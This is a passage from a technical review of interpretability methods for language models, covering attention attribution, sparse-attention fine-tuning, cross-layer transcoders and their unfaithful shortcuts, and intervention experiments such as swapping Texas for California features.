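Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others when it doesn't. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model calculates the sum first.

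The "Sally" result partly supports the small-model account of induction. Information about "Aunt" moves to the next word, where a later head uses it. But the heads that move it in Haiku respond to a first name following a title, and the later heads respond to names in general as well as to the names of aunts and uncles, which is more specific than matching one repeated token. The mechanism also involves many heads, since Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of them. When they froze the patterns of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

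Several gaps remain. An attention weight depends on the scores at all competing positions, so explaining one score does not fully explain the weight. In the two-position example, raising both scores by ln 3 leaves the pattern at half and half, although each score now has a large positive contribution to explain. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing positions, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also set aside word order, which is missing from the residual stream in many models because it is added while computing the scores. They could not work out how Haiku identifies 1945 as correct, because the unexplained remainders hide the inputs from other words.

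The contrast method of Lee and colleagues breaks down the same scores without training a set of sparse features. This avoids the remainders that such features leave, but researchers must first choose which properties to contrast.

### Training a model to attend sparsely

Even with these tools, dozens of heads may carry a single connection. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead, fine-tuning it to use as few attention connections as possible. They added a gate to every pair of positions in every head, which is either open or shut:

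chance that the gate is open = sigmoid(query · key)

A closed gate sets its attention weight to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at or below a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is under the target and eases when it is over.

GPT-2 Small kept 0.22 per cent of its connections and OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44 per cent. For GPT-2, that is fewer than ten connections per head across a 64-token text. The target losses were slightly higher than the original models' losses, at 3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo.

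Circuits in the sparse models were much smaller. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version to account for 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right letter in a copying task. Across all their tasks, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between positions. In attribution graphs for GPT-2, explaining 90 per cent of a typical link between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads. Tracing attention through a graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

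For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 per cent of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Features for "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys of these heads, while features for bracketed text shaped the queries. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with the Haiku result. But the results agree only partly, because Kamath and colleagues changed Haiku's answer by suppressing "opposite" features on the query side. The two studies used different models and languages, so both accounts may be right.

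Barez and colleagues list the need for fine-tuning as the main limitation of this approach. Fine-tuning matters for transfer because the sparse model, like an LN-free model, may have learned to do without something the original uses. Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the original's attention is redundant, but their results are also consistent with the original depending on diffuse attention and the fine-tuned model having learned another method.

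Their own toy experiment shows that the second possibility is real. They trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on attention connections, and both learned to add correctly. The sparse model attended to the digits it was adding, and then to the carried digit only when there was one, while the ordinary model spread information about each digit over all positions. A researcher who studied only the sparse model would find a clear algorithm for addition that the ordinary model doesn't appear to use.

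For GPT-2, Draye and colleagues compared how many heads and connections each model needs. That comparison doesn't show whether the five heads for "large" and "small" do the same job in the original. Because fine-tuning keeps the heads in place, researchers could test this by patching the same five heads in both models. Attribution graphs still generally leave attention unexplained. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that builds these graphs with attention frozen, and they plan to add the sparse-attention method next.

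## Sparse replacement layers, tested where the true algorithm is known

Freezing attention patterns makes only part of a transformer linear, because the MLP layers are nonlinear too. To draw attribution graphs, researchers usually replace the MLP layers with a separately trained network whose parts are sparser and easier to read. This replacement is trained to produce similar outputs but may compute them differently, whereas a frozen attention pattern comes from the original model's own computation on a prompt. Nobody fully knows how a large language model computes its outputs, so the clearest tests for such differences use small networks whose algorithm the researchers wrote themselves.

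### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output vector from its input vector, so it describes what the layer does, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, using wide networks with one hidden layer and a penalty that keeps most features inactive. These transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on interpretability, sparsity and faithfulness to the original model.

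Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output when it is active. Once the attention patterns and LayerNorm divisors are fixed, the strength of the link between two features is a single number. Tracing the same influence through an ordinary MLP layer requires following thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

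The simplest design is the per-layer transcoder (PLT), with a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. But a model may strengthen the same feature over several layers, and PLTs then produce a long chain of near-copies. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to shorten these chains. Its features read from one layer but can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. With x for the residual stream, a for the feature activations and ŷ for the predicted MLP output, layer ℓ works like this:

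a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(encoder(ℓ) × x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over layers k up to ℓ of decoder(k→ℓ) × a(k)

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. In a model with 17 MLP layers, a feature in the third has 15 decoder vectors, one for each layer it can write to. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over features of tanh(c × ‖W‖ × activation)

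Here y is the true MLP output, and W is the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second loss is roughly a count of the active features. The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters, and c sets how soon the tanh levels off. Neither loss measures whether the CLT gets from input to output by the same steps as the original.

The replacement model substitutes the CLT for all the MLP layers. Its errors can build up, because earlier errors change the residual stream that each layer takes as input. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model, which reuses the original's attention patterns and LN divisors and adds a correction wherever the CLT missed the true output. Suppose that an MLP layer adds 5 units in the direction of "Rome" and the CLT predicts 4.4, of which one feature supplies 3. The local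 replacement model adds a constant 0.6. If a researcher switches that feature off, the total falls to 2, because the 0.6 stays fixed. In the original model, the part of the output that the CLT missed might also change.

These corrections appear in attribution graphs as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explanation of their own. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the features behind Haiku's refusal came from.

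Researchers now use the method beyond text. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds local replacement models for part of FLUX.1, an image generator.

### How closely the replacements fit

The largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained had these results:

| | Small 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active per token | 88 | 235 |
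| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

With every MLP layer replaced and no corrections, the 18-layer model's top next-token prediction stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy predictions by selecting prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

They also compared CLTs with PLTs on the 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt rather than to an error node. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with the PLTs. On another prompt, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 links with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. Averages over many prompts also favoured the CLT on both measures, so its graphs were generally more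 complete and easier to follow.

Newer figures vary widely. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59 per cent agreement on tokens for a CLT trained on GPT-2 Small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B with transcoders, but on prompts from its own tasks. For image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) found that CLTs captured 85 to 95 per cent of the variation in MLP outputs. These studies used different models, prompts and measures, so they don't show a trend. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still gives about 50 per cent for full replacement with a CLT.

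A replacement model can also improve on one measure of fit without improving on another. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations report in a post that adding a plain linear connection to PLTs for GPT-2 reduced their reconstruction error but didn't improve their replacement scores. Training the transcoders further on the model's final predictions brought the replacement model's outputs closer to the original's, again without improving the score.

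Even a very good fit would not show that a replacement layer uses the same mechanism as the original. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski trained new MLPs to imitate one MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons. The new MLPs were of the same type as the original. They counted an original neuron as matched if its input and output weights were close to those of a neuron in the copy. A copy of the same size captured 97.7 per cent of the variation in the layer's output and matched 72.6 per cent of the original neurons. A copy with an eighth as many neurons still captured about 85 per cent of the variation. It could have matched at most 12.5 per cent of the original neurons but matched only 0.9 per cent, so it reproduced most of the output with largely different neurons.

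### A transcoder that memorises what the original did not

Transcoders are usefully constrained because they must reproduce the original model's residual stream after every layer, not just its final answer. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same program. But Olah also constructed a case in which a transcoder for a single layer learns the wrong mechanism.

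The original in this experiment takes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons for each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so one neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs in which each number was either zero or between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the right features.

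Olah then mixed in many copies of a single input, p, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p and writes out the whole answer:

contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

Here λ and b are learned numbers. The original handles p with three separate neurons, just as it would handle the same values in any other input. The transcoder had memorised something that the original had not, and its ordinary features for those three inputs had shifted so that they no longer activated on p.

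The sparsity loss explains why this happens. One special feature can replace three ordinary ones on a frequent input, which makes the transcoder sparser without increasing its error. In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and how strongly training penalised active features.

Language models' training data often contains repeated text, and the models memorise some of it. A memorisation feature in a transcoder may therefore reflect memorisation in the original model or be an artefact of the transcoder, and testing both on the memorised text cannot show which.

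### Matching how the layer responds to small changes

The memorised feature gives the right answer on p, but it responds differently from the original when p changes slightly. Take only the first three inputs, and set λ to 1 and b to 2:

| Input | Original | Memorised feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

In the original, changing the first input affects only the first output. The memorised feature makes every output depend on all three inputs. A layer's Jacobian records these dependencies, as a table of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. Olah suggests Jacobian matching, which adds the following penalty to the transcoder's training:

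penalty = ‖J(original) − J(transcoder)‖²

Computing both tables in full would take an enormous amount of computation for a large model. Pushing the input in random directions and comparing how the two outputs respond takes less, and gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, but the ordinary features for the three inputs remained slightly inaccurate.

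The method has two known weaknesses. First, a transcoder can match the Jacobian artificially by adding features with large weights and strongly negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity loss, but they still change how the output responds to the input. The tanh in the sparsity loss discourages this because it penalises weakly active features more than a simple sum of activations would.

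Second, a perfect match may not be desirable. If the original spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, its Jacobian will contain one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for side effects. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would have to reproduce the nine side effects. Olah presents the work as preliminary, and it does not test the penalty on a language model.

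Shabalin and Piotrowski have since measured how well the Jacobians match in real models, on a scale where 1 means the two tables are proportional. A transcoder for a late layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder both closely resemble those of a single neuron in the original. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

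Nobody knows what score a faithful transcoder should get, because of the side effects Olah describes. But that uncertainty doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two groups of features. If the other features captured real steps in the layer's computation, they should have improved the match.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A PLT has to produce each layer's output from that layer's input. In a CLT, an early feature can write directly to a later layer's output, so the CLT can skip steps that the original model performs. Ameisen and colleagues noticed this risk in their own graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with PLTs contains a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT reduces them to features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the PLT graph also shows Copenhagen features activating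 a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph misses it.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the problem in a network with a known algorithm. The researchers set the weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP layer has four neurons that detect differences within each pair:

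e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1. If c and d differ as well, the four values sum to 2 and i = 1. If only one pair differs, they sum to 1 and i = 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

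A CLT and a PLT trained on all 16 possible inputs both reconstructed every MLP output perfectly. The PLT's second layer reads e, f, g and h, as the original's does. The CLT has no active features in its second layer. Eight features in its first layer work as a lookup table and write the results of both steps at once. Four of them correspond to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true. The other four each detect that one of the pairs matches and cancel the results that would then be wrong.

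One simple way to build such a feature is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). It equals 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. If it writes 1 to e and g through its first decoder vector and 1 to i through its second, all the outputs for that input are correct. But suppose that a researcher erases e and g before the second layer can read them:

| Input (1, −1, 1, −1) | i in the original | i from the lookup feature |
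|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1 | 1 |
| e and g erased after the first layer | 0 | 1 |

In the original, i depends on e and g. The lookup feature computes i directly from the inputs, so a graph of the CLT would have no link from the first step to the second. The CLT matches the original's residual stream after every layer but uses a different algorithm, so the comparison with sorting programs is less reassuring for CLTs than for PLTs.

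### Why training favours the shortcut

The sparsity loss makes it cheap for one feature to write to many layers. If a feature has N decoder vectors of equal length, joining them end to end gives a vector only √N times as long. In the table below, each decoder vector has length 1, and both λ and c × activation are also 1:

| Ways to write to four layers | Sparsity loss |
|---|---|
| One feature with four decoder vectors | tanh(√4) = 0.96 |
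| Four features with one decoder vector each | 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05 |

Some CLTs instead keep a fixed number of the most active features and have no such loss, so their training does not penalize additional decoder vectors.

A shallow network usually needs more features than a deep one to compute the same thing, which should favor CLTs that keep the original's intermediate steps. This effect is weaker because many early features have to be active anyway to reconstruct the early layers, and reusing them for later layers requires few extra features. The hand-built network has only 16 inputs, which makes a lookup table easy. The researchers acknowledge that such a table might be impractical for real language, where a CLT might have to learn more of the true steps.

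They suggest several changes, such as limiting each feature to writing to about the next five layers, or rewarding features that track the original model's neurons. The simplest proposal is to measure the length of each decoder vector separately and add the lengths, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is proportional to N. One reader of an early online version had already tried this on Qwen 3 models and found that it made little difference to the number of active features in each layer.

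The tanh may be part of the reason. In the example above, the change would raise the penalty on the single feature only from tanh(2) = 0.96 to tanh(4) = 1.00, still far below 3.05. It would have more effect on weakly active features, for which the tanh has not yet levelled off.

### Signs of the same problem in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs take such shortcuts in language models, a disproportionate share of their active features should be in the early layers. The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 Small with otherwise matching methods. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers across layers, so GPT-2 Small's activations alone don't explain the CLT's imbalance.

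They also traced which layers contributed to the top prediction of Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. The contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers with PLTs, but nearly all of them came from features in the first two layers with a CLT. This comparison is weaker because the researchers used existing CLTs and PLTs that different groups had trained.

A faithful CLT would also show some shift towards early layers. If the original model strengthens a feature over ten layers, a CLT is supposed to represent it once, at the start. One cannot tell from the number of active features whether the CLT has done this or taken a shortcut past ten layers of real computation.

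Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two open CLTs, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The less a feature resembled any neuron in the layer it reads from, the more it tended to write to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as further preliminary evidence that the connections across layers don't match the original model's computation. It could also be that features spread over many layers shouldn't be expected to resemble a single neuron.

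### Two explanations of one licence

Given the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT licence, a common open-source software licence, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The researchers traced this prediction with both kinds of transcoder and got two different accounts of how the model makes it.

With PLTs, two groups of features combine. One promotes forms of "sell" and related words, and receives input from features for software licences and for "and/or". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another such verb. By this account, much of the prediction comes from general grammar, and a smaller contribution from memory determines the exact word.

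The CLT graph also has a feature that favours "sell" and one that responds to the commas in this particular list. But these connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are active on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features. The graph therefore suggests that the model has simply memorised the licence.

The researchers think the PLT account is more plausible, because the verb-list features aren't specific to the licence. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised.

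This shows that the features can control the form of a verb, but not that the model normally relies on them to complete the MIT licence. Pushing the residual stream towards "selling" might change the answer regardless of how the model reached it. There is no ground truth to decide between the two accounts. The researchers acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table, in which case the CLT is right and the intermediate steps in the PLTs are spurious.

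Readers of the early version raised several objections. One reader asked for inputs on which the CLT for the hand-built network gives the wrong output, arguing that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Such inputs are easy to find for a lookup table made of the features above. On (2, −1, 1, 1), the original has e = 2 and g = 0, so i = 1, even though c and d match. All four lookup features are 0 on this input, so the table gives i = 0.

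The researchers welcomed the suggestion but didn't accept that faithfulness depends only on behavior on new inputs. One program might multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication, yet both would give the same answer on every input. The reader replied that such differences mattered only if they led to wrong predictions. Which view is right depends on whether the aim is to predict a model's answers or to find out which steps it performs, as with the competing explanations of small XOR networks.

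Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the whole expression, and asked whether it mattered that the CLT did so. The researchers answered that this original uses two steps, and that a CLT is meant to show how the original solved the problem as well as reconstruct its outputs. The same reader thought the licence example might only show that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers replied that their theory predicts missing intermediate features, and that they were looking for more cases. They also mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which is another reason to be cautious about the CLT's account of the licence.

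### Tasks that researchers partly understand

A few tasks offer a middle ground between hand-built networks and complete language models, because earlier work has identified some of the components involved. Goodfire tested its GPT-2 CLT on one of these tasks, in which the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

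The CLT found features that respond to large numbers and help with the task, but several of them don't compare the two years. One promotes high numbers whatever the starting year, so it favours 62 even after 90. Another is active only for starting years from 06 to 14. Lindsey and colleagues also mention a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

The original model might combine many narrow rules, or the sparsity loss might have split a general comparison into special cases. Goodfire also chose its features from a single prompt, while the earlier study used many prompts, so some of the difference may come from how each study selected its components.

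Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier work found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and appear to add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. The transcoder may give the right answer to every sum and still lose the geometry that makes the original's method general, because its training has no term that preserves it.

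That loss is not inevitable, however. In Llama-3.1-8B, earlier researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in one MLP layer, which respond to numbers in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same cycles in transcoders for that layer. In the largest transcoder from one published set, they picked out 87 features that write to the same part of the layer's output. Of these, 63 closely resemble the known neurons. The table shows how well the model could add after the removal of different components:

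| Removed from the layer's output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| Only the 63 that resemble neurons | 75.2% |

Removing only the other 24 features had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski think they are artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 did far more damage than removing the 63, so the other 24 apparently matter once the 63 are gone. The transcoder found the right components here, although it split their function across more features than the original has neurons.

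### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

In all of these studies, researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. A clear label does not necessarily mean that the original model learned the corresponding concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by fitting sparse autoencoders to untrained networks.

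They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including the trained models, the same models before any training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared. A language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge whether the feature was active at marked places in a text.

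In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. Only the control with new vectors for every token came close to chance. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower, so the test works better at that scale.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure of the text may be responsible. Most words are rare, and a random network still turns each one into a characteristic pattern that a sparse autoencoder can detect. Random networks might also create some of the sparse structure themselves.

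In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference, and Heap and colleagues recommend routinely fitting features to random networks for comparison and measuring how abstract the features are.

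*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses trained language models but leaves part of the autoencoder at its random starting values. This did only modest damage to the language model's predictions when the reconstructions replaced its real activations. Autoencoders whose random decoder vectors could change slightly during training closely matched fully trained ones and sometimes beat them.

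Both studies concern sparse autoencoders, but some transcoders have a similar weakness. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and these accounted for 13.7 per cent of all feature activity. Roughly half of the matched features were neuron features. In a smaller transcoder trained by the same method, many of the other features still pointed largely in their random starting directions. A second training method moved most active features well away from where they began, so the problem depends partly on the training method.

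## Testing a stand-in's claims by intervening in the original

Researchers can test a transcoder-based explanation more directly by changing a feature's contribution inside the original model and checking whether the effects match what the explanation predicts. Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis until such an experiment supports it.

### From a graph to an experiment

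In the 18-layer model's graph for the earlier prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", features for "Digital" lead to features that promote an initial D, and these lead to features for "DA" and for the full answer, "DAG". The test goes like this:

1. Choose a group of features with a similar role, such as those active on "Digital", and read off the graph which later features they should affect.
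2. Run the original on the prompt and record its internal values.
3. Run it again with the group's contribution to the MLP outputs changed, for example reversed, and with the recorded attention patterns held fixed.
4. Use the transcoder to read the later features from the new residual stream, and compare them and the output with the first run.

Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for "DA", as one would expect from the graph.

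The third step is awkward with a cross-layer transcoder because each feature writes to several layers. Suppose a feature supplies 2 units of the first MLP layer's output and 1 unit of the second's. In the original, the second layer may produce its unit only because it reads the first layer's 2. If a researcher subtracts 2 in the first layer, the second layer's unit also disappears. Subtracting 1 in the second layer as well would remove 4 units in total instead of 3.

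Constrained patching avoids this double counting. Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what each MLP output in that range should be after the change, and fix the outputs at those values. MLP layers beyond the range respond to the change normally. Iterative patching, an alternative, also recalculates the features inside the range. This captures indirect effects there, but errors can build up because the features are repeatedly encoded and decoded.

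The range has to end somewhere, because holding every MLP output fixed would leave nothing to test. In most of their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues tried several end points and used the one with the largest effect, so the reported effects are probably larger than they would be if the range had been chosen in advance.

Ameisen and colleagues also usually push features to negative values instead of zero. In the earlier "Rome" example, setting the feature to zero removes 3 of the MLP layer's 5 units, and the remaining 2 may be enough to produce the same answer. Reversing the feature leaves −1. They suspect that they have to overcompensate because their features capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the expected role. They describe the choice of strength as somewhat ad hoc. In the "DAG" example, reversing the single feature for a middle A had only a minor effect,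 but setting it to −5 times its normal value had a clear one.

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is nearly guaranteed. Suppose feature A excites feature B in the graph, B excites C, and C promotes "Austin". With attention frozen, the link from A to B is a fixed linear calculation that the experiment repeats, so suppressing A will almost always weaken B. A better test is whether C and "Austin" also weaken. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore give most weight to changes in the original model's output, which are simple to interpret and aren't nearly guaranteed in this way.

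### How well graphs predict effects

To check graphs more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues calculated how much each feature should influence every later one. They scaled the links into each feature so that their sizes summed to 1, multiplied the links along each path, and added the products. If A supplies half of B's input and B supplies 40 per cent of C's, the path through B gives A an influence of 0.2 on C.

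They then ablated features in the original and measured how much later features changed. Over 20 prompts, the average Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. This measure compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no effect, or the reverse. Both quantities ignore sign, so the correlation doesn't show whether a feature that is predicted to excite another one does so.

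Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1, using 86 graphs from their own case studies. They ablated each of the 30 most influential features in a graph and measured the effects on the other 29. They did this in the original model because the same ablations in the stand-in would agree with the graph by definition. The correlation between predicted influence and actual effect averaged 0.68 for graphs that explain a feature in the image part of the model and 0.55 for the text part, with individual graphs ranging from 0.32 to 0.90. Pairs of features with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold in their actual effects.

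A harder test is to disturb the original and the local replacement model in the same way and compare everything that changes. Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the resulting changes in the two models one layer after the intervention, and the match worsened with each further layer. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer ones. The largest transcoders reproduced the original's activations best but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the changes, so a closer fit to normal activations doesn't guarantee a better account of how the original responds to interventions.

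Most of the successful case studies test much less, which may explain why they seem at odds with these results. They change several features at once and check whether other groups of features and the output move in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" correctly with 95. In the graph, one pathway works out the last digit from 6 and 9, while others estimate the rough size of the sum. If the original also keeps these apart, a researcher should be able to spoil the last digit without changing the rest:

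| Features suppressed | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 98 |
| Numbers ending in 9 | 91 |

In both cases the first digit stayed the same and the last one changed, as the graph implies. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the inputs weakened the model's internal size estimate but did not change the last-digit pathway.

The experiment supports separate pathways for the last digit and the size, but it doesn't show how Haiku combines two digits. A lookup table and the trigonometric method described earlier could both keep the last digit separate. When Haiku answers 98 with the 6 suppressed, it may have added 9 to itself, which gives 18 and so a last digit of 8. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92, and Haiku answers 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against taking such number patterns too seriously.

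### From Dallas to Sacramento

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Haiku might have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The graph contains both a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a two-step route, in which features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

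In the original model, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital. Haiku then named other state capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

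They then took the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the "Texas" features. Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppressions, because many kinds of damage can make a model lose the right answer, but few would make it name the capital of California. Other swaps like this also worked, although features for places that aren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

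Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs cover only a small fraction of the mechanism. The Dallas result is good evidence that Haiku can use an intermediate step on this prompt, but we can't infer much from it about how often a graph for a new prompt will be right.

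Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software for the method, and repeated the swap in Gemma 2 2B. They set the "Texas" features to −4 times their normal values and the "California" features to 10 times theirs, over layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30 per cent. In a second experiment, they reversed and doubled the features for Spanish as the model continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and the model switched to English. The team included Lindsey and Ameisen, so this replication in another model is not independent.

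### Swaps with random controls

Neither Dallas experiment included a control with unrelated features. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, added one. They also used Gemma 2 2B, but they let its attention respond to the changes. Their method groups features automatically, according to how they respond to a handful of related prompts. For each pair of prompts, they suppressed the features for the first prompt's concepts, amplified those for the second's, and checked whether the model gave the second answer. The random control used the same number of features from the same layers:

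| Task | Pairs | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Another control used the graph's most influential features regardless of their meaning, and matched their total influence to that of the labelled ones. It succeeded on only 4.2 per cent of the state pairs. When Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect 49 other states to Austin, their automatic groups succeeded 40 times, groups that people had labelled for the Dallas prompt succeeded 38 times, and random features never succeeded. So the meaning of the features matters, and the result doesn't depend on one team's labels.

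In three of the four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. So if an intervention stops the model from answering "Austin", that is poor evidence that a feature represents Texas. Getting the model to answer "Sacramento" instead is much better evidence, but many claims about circuits rest on suppression alone.

For each pair, Birardi and Paulo searched over different strengths and over combinations of features for the city, the state and the capital, and counted the pair as a success if any setting worked. They gave the random features a comparable search over strengths, so the comparison is fair. But some settings amplified features for the capital itself, which could produce the right answer without any step through the state, so the 72.8 per cent success rate does not measure how often Gemma reasons in two steps.

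### A rhyme that smaller models don't seem to plan

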